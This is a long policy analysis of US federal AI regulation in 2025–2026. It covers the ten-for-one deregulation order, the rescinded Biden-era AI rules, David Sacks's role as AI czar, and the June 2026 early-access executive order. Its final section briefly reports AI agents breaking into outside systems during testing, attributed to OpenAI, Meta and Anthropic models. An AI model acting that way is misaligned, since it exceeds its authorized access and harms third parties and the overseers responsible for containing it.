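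Commerce then needs ten repeals that together save that much. Each could save $5 million a year over the same period, or one could save nearly $50 million a year and the other nine very little. Agencies can also count surplus repeals and savings from earlier years toward the requirement. The table shows how the requirement changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Repeals still needed | Savings still needed |
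|---|---|---|
| Ten-year rule, nothing banked, allowance of zero | 10 | $307 million |
| Permanent rule, nothing banked, allowance of zero | 10 | $624 million |
| Ten-year rule, with four repeals and $100 million banked | 6 | $207 million |
| Ten-year rule, but the department must cut its total costs by $100 million | 10 | $407 million |
| Full exemption | 0 | $0 |

A cheap rule needs as many repeals as an expensive one. If Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal had cost $1 million a year, its ten-year total would have been about $6 million by Clark's accounting. Clark suggested that OIRA might exempt a rule with trivial costs, but his example was a rule that cost $50,000 in total. The reporting proposal would cost more than 100 times that, so Commerce might have to find ten repeals for a rule that reached at most 15 companies.

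Agencies had little trouble meeting the ten-to-one ratio. According to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, they completed 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones in fiscal year 2025. If each of the five used up ten deregulatory actions, 596 were left over, enough for 59 more significant rules. OIRA put the year's savings at $211.8 billion, and the $307 million for the AI rule is less than 0.2% of that.

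OIRA listed only nine Commerce actions for the year, on subjects such as firearms export licenses, grant rules and environmental reviews. Even if all nine were repeals, Commerce would have been one short of the ten it needed for a single AI rule. It could ask the OMB director to transfer a surplus repeal from another agency. Clark also let agencies count the formal withdrawal of a significant proposal from before Trump's inauguration as a repeal, though they could not count any savings from it. Commerce could therefore withdraw Biden's proposed AI reporting rule and count that as one of the ten repeals needed for a new rule.

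A White House that wanted an AI rule could quickly find enough rules to repeal, so the number of repeals the order requires does not prevent one. The order mainly ensures that no department can issue a significant rule without the budget office's help.

### Which exemptions an AI rule could use

The order exempts rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration matters. A rule about stolen model weights or AI-assisted cyberattacks may not qualify as a national security rule, because Clark's test is narrower than the order's wording. The rule's main direct benefit must be to national or homeland security. If the rule creates binding duties, OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to issue it without the usual public comment.

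This second condition is hard for a reporting rule to meet. Commerce took public comments on its 2024 proposal and could not easily argue two years later that it had no time to take them again. A department that wants the national security exemption therefore has a reason to consult the public less, and consulting less makes the rule easier to challenge in court.

Clark's other exemptions mostly give a department more time. In an emergency, or to meet a deadline set by Congress or a court, it may issue the rule first and find the repeals later. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, Commerce could plausibly call its reporting rule an emergency measure, but it would usually still have to make the ten repeals.

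The broadest exemption lets the OMB director exempt any rule, and requires the director to do so if the White House chief of staff or the deputy chief of staff for policy asks. The White House could therefore exempt an AI reporting rule from the entire system with a short memo.

### DOGE and the independent agencies

On 19 February 2025, Trump ordered departments to review their existing rules. They had 60 days to work with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting initiative, and send OIRA a list of rules in seven categories. One category covered rules that "significantly and unjustifiably" impede technological innovation, among other things. Another covered rules that addressed important matters without clear authority in a statute.

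The same order told agencies to focus their enforcement on rules that statutes squarely authorize and to begin the "deconstruction of the overbearing and burdensome administrative state" (quoted in Crews 2026, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*). The enforcement instruction matters because a department can stop enforcing a rule in a day, while repealing one may take a year.

It is difficult to tell how many repeals DOGE caused. OIRA's list gives each action's title but not its origin, and many of the repeals involved rules that the departments themselves described as obsolete. DOGE also had few AI rules to look for, because Biden's departments had finished few.

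OMB later made review faster for repeals than for new rules. Under an October 2025 memo, OIRA reviews most repeals within 28 days and those of "facially unlawful" rules within 14, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. OIRA can take up to 90 days to review other significant rules, and sometimes another 30.

Issuing rules through the independent agencies would not avoid these orders. Clark applied the ten-for-one order to them too, except for the Federal Reserve's work on monetary policy. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* records that OIRA reviewed its first FCC rule in 2025. The government's 2026 agenda lists the FCC and FTC among the agencies that the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026) calls "historically independent."

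### What happened to Biden's AI rules

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 on barriers to American AI leadership directed agencies to suspend or rescind anything they had done under Biden's AI order that conflicted with the new policy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and required OMB to revise its guidance on how the government uses AI. OMB issued two memos on 3 April, one on using AI and one on buying it, according to a White House list. Both memos apply to federal agencies and put no general duty on developers.

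Commerce's proposed reporting rule was an obvious target for a deregulatory administration. Besides large models, it covered computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, and it would have required companies to report their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). At full speed, a cluster of that size could reach the rule's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in less than 12 days, so Commerce had good reason to ask about plans as well as finished models.

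The proposal seems to have lapsed quietly. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump had revoked Biden's instruction to write the rule, so Commerce could end the effort by doing nothing.

The AI diffusion rule was harder to abandon because Biden's Commerce Department had already issued it in January 2025. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It expanded licensing for exports of advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Certain companies from the most trusted tier could exceed the limits on building in the second tier only if they kept 75% of their AI computing power in the first, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

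The diffusion rule also added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. This control came closer to a federal duty on frontier developers than anything else Biden's departments finished. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to withdraw the rule. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. But the announcement did not itself repeal the rule. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Commerce told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. Until Commerce publishes the notice, a company that ignores the rule is relying on an enforcement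 policy that Commerce could reverse.

Chip exports were still subject to the rules from before January 2025 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). Commerce also issued three guidance documents that day to strengthen controls on AI chips. One warned exporters that they may need a license or face penalties if they know a buyer will use chips to train AI models (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*).

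Commerce has been slow to issue a replacement. On 5 March 2026 it insisted that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome (Freifeld, 2026). Commerce withdrew the draft eight days later. A former official thought the administration was divided on how to combine AI dominance with national security. If so, the withdrawal is weaker evidence of hostility to regulation, since some officials evidently wanted a strict rule.

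According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, the withdrawn draft had never appeared in the Federal Register, so withdrawing it did not cancel any existing license requirement. Commerce had been left with an old set of controls, a Biden rule it did not enforce, and no replacement.

### Health software and the AI Action Plan

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already had a narrower AI rule in force. The rule, which HHS finished in December 2023, requires makers of certified health-record software to tell clinicians how certain predictive tools were built and tested. A hospital might use such a tool to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis. The rule sets no minimum standard of quality for the tools, so it resembles the disclosure duties that some skeptics of regulation accept.

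In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader cut to its health software rules. They remain in force until the department issues a final rule. But the proposal suggests that even a limited transparency rule, on a subject where mistakes can injure patients, has little protection in this administration.

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. One of its aims was to remove red tape, as American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI* (2026) notes. Under the plan, OMB was to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that unnecessarily hinder AI. The plan also called for asking the public for examples of such rules and reviewing Biden-era FTC investigations and orders that might burden AI companies.

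The plan extends deregulation beyond rules about AI. A privacy rule for hospitals or a safety rule for trucks may slow the use of AI without mentioning it. Changes to those rules could matter more to most businesses than ending a reporting duty for 15 companies, but would be hard to find in a count of AI rules.

### How many AI rules there are

Surprisingly, the most widely available count of AI rules, Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, shows hardly any drop in AI-related federal regulations under Trump. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), and the others come from the 2026 edition.

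| Year | AI-related federal regulations |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 |
| 2023 | 25 |
| 2024 | 59 |
| 2025 | 58 |

For the 2025 edition, researchers counted AI regulations by searching the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for the phrase "artificial intelligence." The journal prints executive orders as well as rules, so the count includes Trump's January order to remove AI regulations. In 2025, the Executive Office of the President accounted for 28 of the 58 items, almost half.

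The examples Stanford HAI described are more informative than the total. Only two of the seven items it listed from 2025 came from cabinet departments: the diffusion rule and a Justice Department rule restricting transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries. Biden's administration published both in January, along with an order on AI data centers. The other four items were executive orders by Trump, none of which put a safety duty on developers.

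A repeal can also raise the count. If Commerce publishes its notice formally rescinding the diffusion rule, a keyword search will find both the rule and the notice, adding two items to the record even though no duty remains in force.

### How many rules agencies repealed

Counts of all federal rules do show a large shift toward repeal, but the size of the shift depends on who counts.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Deregulatory | Regulatory | Ratio |
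|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA | Fiscal 2025 | All qualifying repeals, including guidance; significant new rules | 646 | 5 | 129 to 1 |
| OIRA | Fiscal 2025 | Only repeals that changed the Code of Federal Regulations; significant new rules | 218 | 5 | 43 to 1 |
| American Action Forum | 2026, to April | Rules that agencies labeled under the ten-for-one order | 27 | 4 | About 7 to 1 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | First half of 2026 | Significant rules in the Federal Register | 59 | 28 | About 2 to 1 |

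The April figures are from American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026), and the last row is from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). Both think tanks favor less regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make the administration's record look worse. The last ratio is the fairest test of whether agencies have stopped making rules, because it applies the same standard of significance to both sides of the ratio. By that measure, agencies issued about one significant new rule a week.

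OIRA's figure of 646 includes some very small changes, such as permission to import fresh wasabi from Indonesia and to color food with butterfly pea flowers, the end of the rule requiring airline passengers to remove their shoes, and dozens of changes to the Forest Service's guidance on grazing. OIRA defends counting guidance because guidance can burden people as much as a formal rule. That is true, but then it makes little sense to compare small changes in guidance with only the most important new rules.

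The savings are just as uneven. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* found that HHS had counted among its savings a Medicare payment update that the law requires every year. Using its own method, American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) estimated net savings of $129.7 billion for calendar year 2025, most of it from two actions. By July 2026, the total for fiscal year 2026 had reached about $1.1 trillion, much of it from a single repeal. If a court struck down that repeal, most of the year's savings could disappear.

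The National Law Review expects OMB's faster procedures for repeals to lead to more lawsuits. If a court overturns a repeal, the old rule usually comes back, and Clark left it to OIRA to decide case by case how the reversal affects the department's ten-for-one balance. A count published in the meantime would still include the repeal.

The counts also leave out new burdens. Commerce's May 2025 guidance on AI chips made exporters more cautious about their customers, yet it does not appear among the department's nine actions for that year. Agencies do not have to list rules on military or foreign affairs in the Unified Agenda. According to The Washington Times (2026), Crews praised the administration's "extraordinary restraint" in making rules but warned that it had intervened more in other ways, such as through tariffs and partial nationalizations.

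In AI policy, officials who dislike general rules have still been willing to intervene in particular cases. The export-control restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 affected one developer's business more than Commerce's reporting rule would have affected all 15 companies.

The departments' record still supports the forecasters. As of early December 2026, no cabinet department appears to have issued a final rule under Trump that requires developers to test their models for severe risks, report incidents or publish a safety framework. Roberts was also right about 2025, at least for the cabinet departments.

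### What a department could do without Congress

A new Commerce Secretary who wanted a reporting rule could still use the Defense Production Act, and a president could direct Commerce to use it again. But Trump's February 2025 order requires the department to apply a strict legal test to its own rules. According to Clark's summary, the order treats a rule as suspect if it rests on anything other than the "best reading" of its statute. A reporting rule would pass that test more easily for models with clear military uses than for other models.

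The courts may narrow agencies' powers further. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argue that Congress gave an agency power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The center thinks a win for the plaintiffs could revive the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking Congress may hand to agencies and which judges have rarely used to strike down a law. A revived doctrine would most threaten vague grants of power, including those in any new AI statute that left the main decisions to the Commerce Department.

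Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing specific deadlines and duties into law. If a statute required Commerce to issue an AI rule within 180 days, as the FRONTIER Act would for safety frameworks, Commerce could issue the rule first when the deadline was imminent and find the ten repeals afterward. Clark would still count the rule's full cost, and any provisions Commerce added beyond what the statute required might have to wait for their repeals. The ten-for-one order could not delay the Act's duty to report incidents, because the bill itself imposes it.

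## What the AI czar could and could not decide

As AI czar, David Sacks never had the power to block a department's AI rule, which the budget office can do by refusing to approve it. Even so, lawyers at Skadden read his appointment as a sign of light regulation, and many later accounts credit or blame him for what the administration did. He left the post in March 2026, so decisions made during his tenure can be compared with later ones.

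### A part-time post

Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024, writing that Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency. *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) reports that Sacks, as a special government employee, could work for the government for at most 130 days a year, with or without pay. He did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but he did have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings. He also kept his job at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded.

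Sacks did not need Senate confirmation either. In a May 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited reports that the role was originally larger. According to those reports, it shrank because Sacks did not want to give up his stake in Craft or take a full-time job that required confirmation.

No statute let Sacks, as czar, issue a rule, fine a company or veto a department's proposal. To change what developers had to do, he needed to persuade someone with power, such as the president, a department head or a majority in Congress. *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes *Time* magazine, which found it unclear how much power the role had but expected Sacks to have "Trump's ear."

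Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of a five-day week comes to 130 days over a year, which is the limit. In a September 2025 letter, Warren and seven other Democratic-aligned lawmakers asked whether he had already passed it. Any day with more than trivial work counts, and Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have reached 130 days on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft had said that Sacks was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House had said that it counted only the days on which he did the czar's work, but neither published a count. If he worked half time, he would have worked about 84 of the 167 business days up to the date of the letter. The lawmakers had good reason to ask, but they had not shown a violation.

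### Drafting for other people to decide

Trump assigned Sacks work mainly through executive orders, beginning with the January 2025 review of Biden's AI policies. That July, Sacks signed the AI Action Plan with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. In the December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to write a recommendation to Congress for a national framework. Sacks could influence all of these documents, but none gave him the final decision.

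His position on state laws is the easiest to document, because he argued for it in public. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the administration's objections to state intervention at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. His contribution to the December order is harder to determine. Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order* shows that the White House softened the title from "eliminating state law obstruction" to "ensuring a national policy framework," but comparing the two texts cannot show who asked for the change.

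The policy Sacks had worked on longest depended on votes in Congress, which he did not control. The White House published its legislative framework six days before he confirmed that he was leaving. He told Bloomberg that he would keep promoting it, according to Reuters reporter Bose. In June he was still calling for "one rulebook" and a compromise with Congress.

Bose also wrote that Sacks "presided over" a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China. That wording seems right, because the Commerce Department issues the export rules, and Sacks could argue for looser ones but not issue them himself.

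### Investments and waivers

Critics objected that Sacks was advising on industries in which he had invested. Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

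The White House waived Sacks's remaining conflicts of interest. Its memo of 5 March 2025, quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, let him work on policy affecting the digital asset industry as a whole. Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. A second waiver, in June, covered Sacks's AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025).

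Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers." Her most useful criticism is that the crypto waiver gave Sacks's stake in Craft's portfolio as less than 3.8% of his total assets, without a dollar figure. Such a stake could be worth up to $380,000 for someone with $10 million in assets, or up to $38 million for someone with $1 billion. The advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign, in a statement carried by Common Dreams.

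Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the New York Times for its investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that the conflict-of-interest narrative was "false." She said the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI investment he should sell and which he could keep, and that government service had cost him money. A White House spokeswoman said he had addressed potential conflicts.

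A waiver lets an official lawfully work on a matter, but it doesn't remove the official's financial interest in it. An investor with hundreds of AI-related holdings could expect to gain from light regulation. But it would be a mistake to attribute the policy to these investments, because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before he chose Sacks, and an adviser with no holdings could have given the same advice.

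### Sacks's own reasons

Sacks's main argument was that the United States might lose the AI race to China if an agency approved AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. He told Fox Business in June 2026 that the American lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

If the lead is that short, a 90-day wait before release would use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day wait a ninth to a sixth. But the wait would delay the release without stopping research, since developers can work on the next model while officials examine the last one. In that case the delay stays at 90 days instead of growing with every model.

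Sacks also thought official approval unnecessary. He took the danger from Anthropic's Mythos model seriously, describing it as at the level of a cyber weapon. But Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public, so he said on his podcast that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist" (Pigman 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). This is a good argument about Anthropic but a weaker one about its competitors, because it works only as long as every developer with such a model also withholds it.

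Sacks also worried that voluntary rules do not stay voluntary. In August he warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI," according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers, who cannot simply opt out of it. Sacks thought a similar body for AI could start with voluntary standards and later disadvantage open models, whose weights anyone can download. If he is right, the administration's voluntary agreements make binding rules more likely than the forecasters of 2024 supposed.

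Sacks did not rule out regulation. He told Fox Business that he was open to evidence of a real problem but saw very little, and compared the mood to a "moral panic." By September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he was still saying that safety was up to developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### A new title and the same telephone

Sacks announced his departure on 26 March 2026, saying that he had used up his time as a special government employee. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), to co-chair it with Kratsios. Its members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The council advises the president and makes recommendations (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). Trump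 had said in 2024 that Sacks would lead it, so the main change was that he was no longer AI czar.

The TechCrunch article *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) predicted that Sacks would be much further from the center of power. But eight weeks later he was a main figure in a dispute over whether Trump would sign an order on frontier AI.

The order would have invited developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

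Pigman, citing Politico, reported that Sacks had called Trump that morning without the knowledge of White House staff, who believed Sacks supported the order. Semafor reported that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk prevailed with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied this, saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cited another explanation from Politico, that too few chief executives could attend the ceremony.

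Almost everything known about the private conversations comes from unnamed people, some of them officials who had just lost the argument and had a reason to blame an outsider. Several outlets carried similar stories, but they may have relied on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The on-the-record evidence consists of Trump's remarks, the two denials, and Sacks's podcast comments against government approvals. It shows that Sacks and Trump shared an objection, but not that Sacks changed Trump's mind. One of the unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation."

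### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with several of the order's features, citing "a source familiar." Readers can check this claim against the draft that Trump had refused to sign, which Gizmodo published in full.

| Feature credited to Sacks | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
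| Length of government access before release to other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Voluntary participation | Yes | Yes |
| No authority to create a licensing requirement | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| Coverage of advanced models only | Yes, above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Yes, above a classified threshold for cyber abilities |

Only the first row changed. Sacks may have won the other three points before the draft leaked, or defended them in June against officials who, according to Axios, wanted the program to be mandatory. The texts don't show whether he did either, but they rule out the idea that he turned a mandatory program into a voluntary one between 21 May and 2 June.

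BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, the lobbying firm's managing director and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, is one of the few insiders to have commented under his own name. He thinks Sacks perhaps "won the battle" by delaying the order but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document, and the wording of the two texts supports his view.

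The effects plausibly traceable to Sacks are therefore a 12-day delay and a 60-day cut in the government's maximum access to a model, in a program that no company had to join. In May he reportedly wanted no order at all, but Trump signed one. Senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to two unnamed officials cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

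Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that AI policy depended on who had last talked to the president. That looks a little too strong after 2 June, since the aides who wanted an order got one despite the calls. They also thought that voluntary cooperation had become the most this White House would accept, not a first step, and that view has held up better. Frazier had a stake in the order because he had earlier proposed a similar review period.

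### From one adviser to a task force

In September Trump promised to form an "AI Force," ruled out any slowdown and called the fear that AI could threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as leading it together.

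All four have full-time government jobs with staff and some legal authority, which Sacks lacked, but this gives them limited power to regulate AI. Clayton runs intelligence agencies, Michael works on military technology and Kupor manages federal personnel policy. Only Ferguson leads an agency that regulates private companies in general. The task force cannot issue an AI rule, and the FTC would need a statute and White House review to do so.

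The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, after its first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which gives it until about 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, the council that Sacks had gone to co-chair. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." If Sacks still co-chairs the council, he will have a more formal role in deciding which risks the government takes seriously than he had in May, when he apparently relied on a phone call.

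In November, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had begun reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The reported arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. It also suggests that AI policy did not return to the departments when the czar's job ended.

### Decisions before and after March 2026

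If a czar hostile to regulation had been the main obstacle to federal rules, one would expect things to change once he left.

| Date | Decision | New binding safety duty on developers in general? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | No |
| May 2025 | Commerce stops enforcing the AI diffusion rule | No |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | No |
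| March 2026 | White House publishes its legislative framework | No |
| **26 March 2026** | **Sacks leaves the post** | |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to models | No, voluntary |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the order on early access | No, voluntary |
| June 2026 | Administration restricts foreign access to Fable 5 | No, one company only |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | No, voluntary |

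The administration became more involved with frontier AI after March, and the new model Mythos is a better explanation for this than one adviser's departure. Mythos alarmed officials at about that time, and the summer's incidents followed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts the May agreements with Lutnick's complaint a year earlier that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Lutnick was still Commerce Secretary in May, which suggests that the same officials had changed course.

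Sacks remained involved during the second period. He intervened in May and helped to negotiate in June, and CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in September. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether the title mattered than of what would happen if he stopped advising Trump altogether. The title seems to have mattered little. The Pentagon also did not need the czar's help to act against an AI company. Earlier in 2026, according to Gizmodo, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose."

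The last column does not change. A czar who dislikes regulation probably makes a rule somewhat less likely, since he can delay a decision or soften a draft. But Trump could have overruled Sacks at any time. He largely did so on 2 June, though he went no further than a voluntary program.

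## How the White House responded to AI incidents in 2026

In early 2026 the White House asked very little of the companies that build frontier models. By December it had secured promises from six of them to hire outside auditors before the end of the year. Most of the steps in between followed some kind of alarm, and the order of events gives some idea of what prompts this administration to act and how far it will go.

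### Mythos and the canceled signing

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April but gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by June it had found thousands and could also work out how to exploit them, which saves hackers much of the time needed to prepare an attack.

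Financial officials reacted quickly. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Wall Street chief executives about Anthropic's Mythos. Their alarm was probably genuine, because the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract at the time and the officials had no reason to advertise its product.

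According to EY, the administration announced on 5 May that several developers had agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examine their new models before release. Officials also drafted an executive order on early access, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May, perhaps after a call from Sacks. EY instead points to concerns that White House officials and companies had raised about the effect on innovation. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony.

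### What the June order does

The June order deals almost entirely with hacking. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain how its early-access program works:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
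3. The developer releases the model first to "trusted partners," which it selects together with the government.

The word "may" lets a developer decline at the second step. It can probably avoid the first step too, since the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that nobody has submitted. The order contains no penalty for staying out. Levi and colleagues still expect companies to feel pressure to take part, because those that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early federal help with cybersecurity or become trusted partners. That pressure may be weak for a company that sells little to the government.

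The rejected May draft gave the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR. At an illustrative cost of $25 million for each week of delay, a developer would lose about $321 million over 90 days, about $107 million over 30 days and $50 million over 14 days. The real cost may be lower, because the developer can finish its own tests during the same weeks. But the government has less power during this period than it would under a licensing system. If its testers discovered on the 29th day that a model could shut down a power grid, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not allow them to require it.

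Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, verifies reported flaws, decides which to fix first and helps distribute patches. This is a sensible response to a model like Mythos, which can find flaws faster than software companies can fix them. The water utility in the earlier example might gain more from it than from a duty on developers, since a patched control system resists intruders whatever model they use. But companies take part voluntarily, and Trump could not appropriate money for it by order. He told the budget office to check whether existing grant programs had funds for developing tools that detect flaws.

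The clause on licensing is narrow. It provides that nothing in the order "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite the order as authority for a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and agencies keep any powers they already have by statute. The administration used such a power that same month to restrict foreign access to Fable 5.

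Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, had a similar worry. He told O'Brien that the order was "a step in the right direction," but that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent." He feared that officials could use it against a company they were already fighting, such as Anthropic. Officials later restricted an Anthropic model through export controls, without needing the order.

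King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) called the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far, which is true partly because so little had come before it. Trump invited developers to take part, whereas Biden had used a statute to require reports from them, so PPC Land overstated the similarity when it described a "full circle" back to Biden's policy. Levi and colleagues more aptly compare the order to the testing promises that companies gave Biden in July 2023. The White House also tried to limit expectations, insisting in a social media post quoted by O'Brien that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation.

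### Break-ins and the "hoax"

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The June order offered little protection because its early-access program examines what a model can do shortly before release, while these agents did their damage during OpenAI's own tests. The agencies' deadline for designing the program was also not until 1 August.

Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

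By September some of the most urgent warnings were coming from the people who ran the AI laboratories. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside OpenAI had raised concerns that the government would have wanted to hear before the first break-in, and no federal rule required the company to report them. The FRONTIER Act's regular summaries of risks from internal use might have revealed those concerns, though a company that ignores its staff's warnings might also omit them from a summary.

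Trump responded on 14 September in posts quoted by the Associated Press. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX," along with "all other things bad" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, 2026).

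These are separate claims, and some are better than others. The June order shows that Trump's administration took AI-assisted hacking seriously, so "all other things bad" cannot be its considered view. A more charitable reading is that Trump was denying only that AI might wipe out humanity. Many supporters of incident reporting need not disagree with him about that, because theft of a model's weights or an attack on a hospital is bad enough to justify a report.

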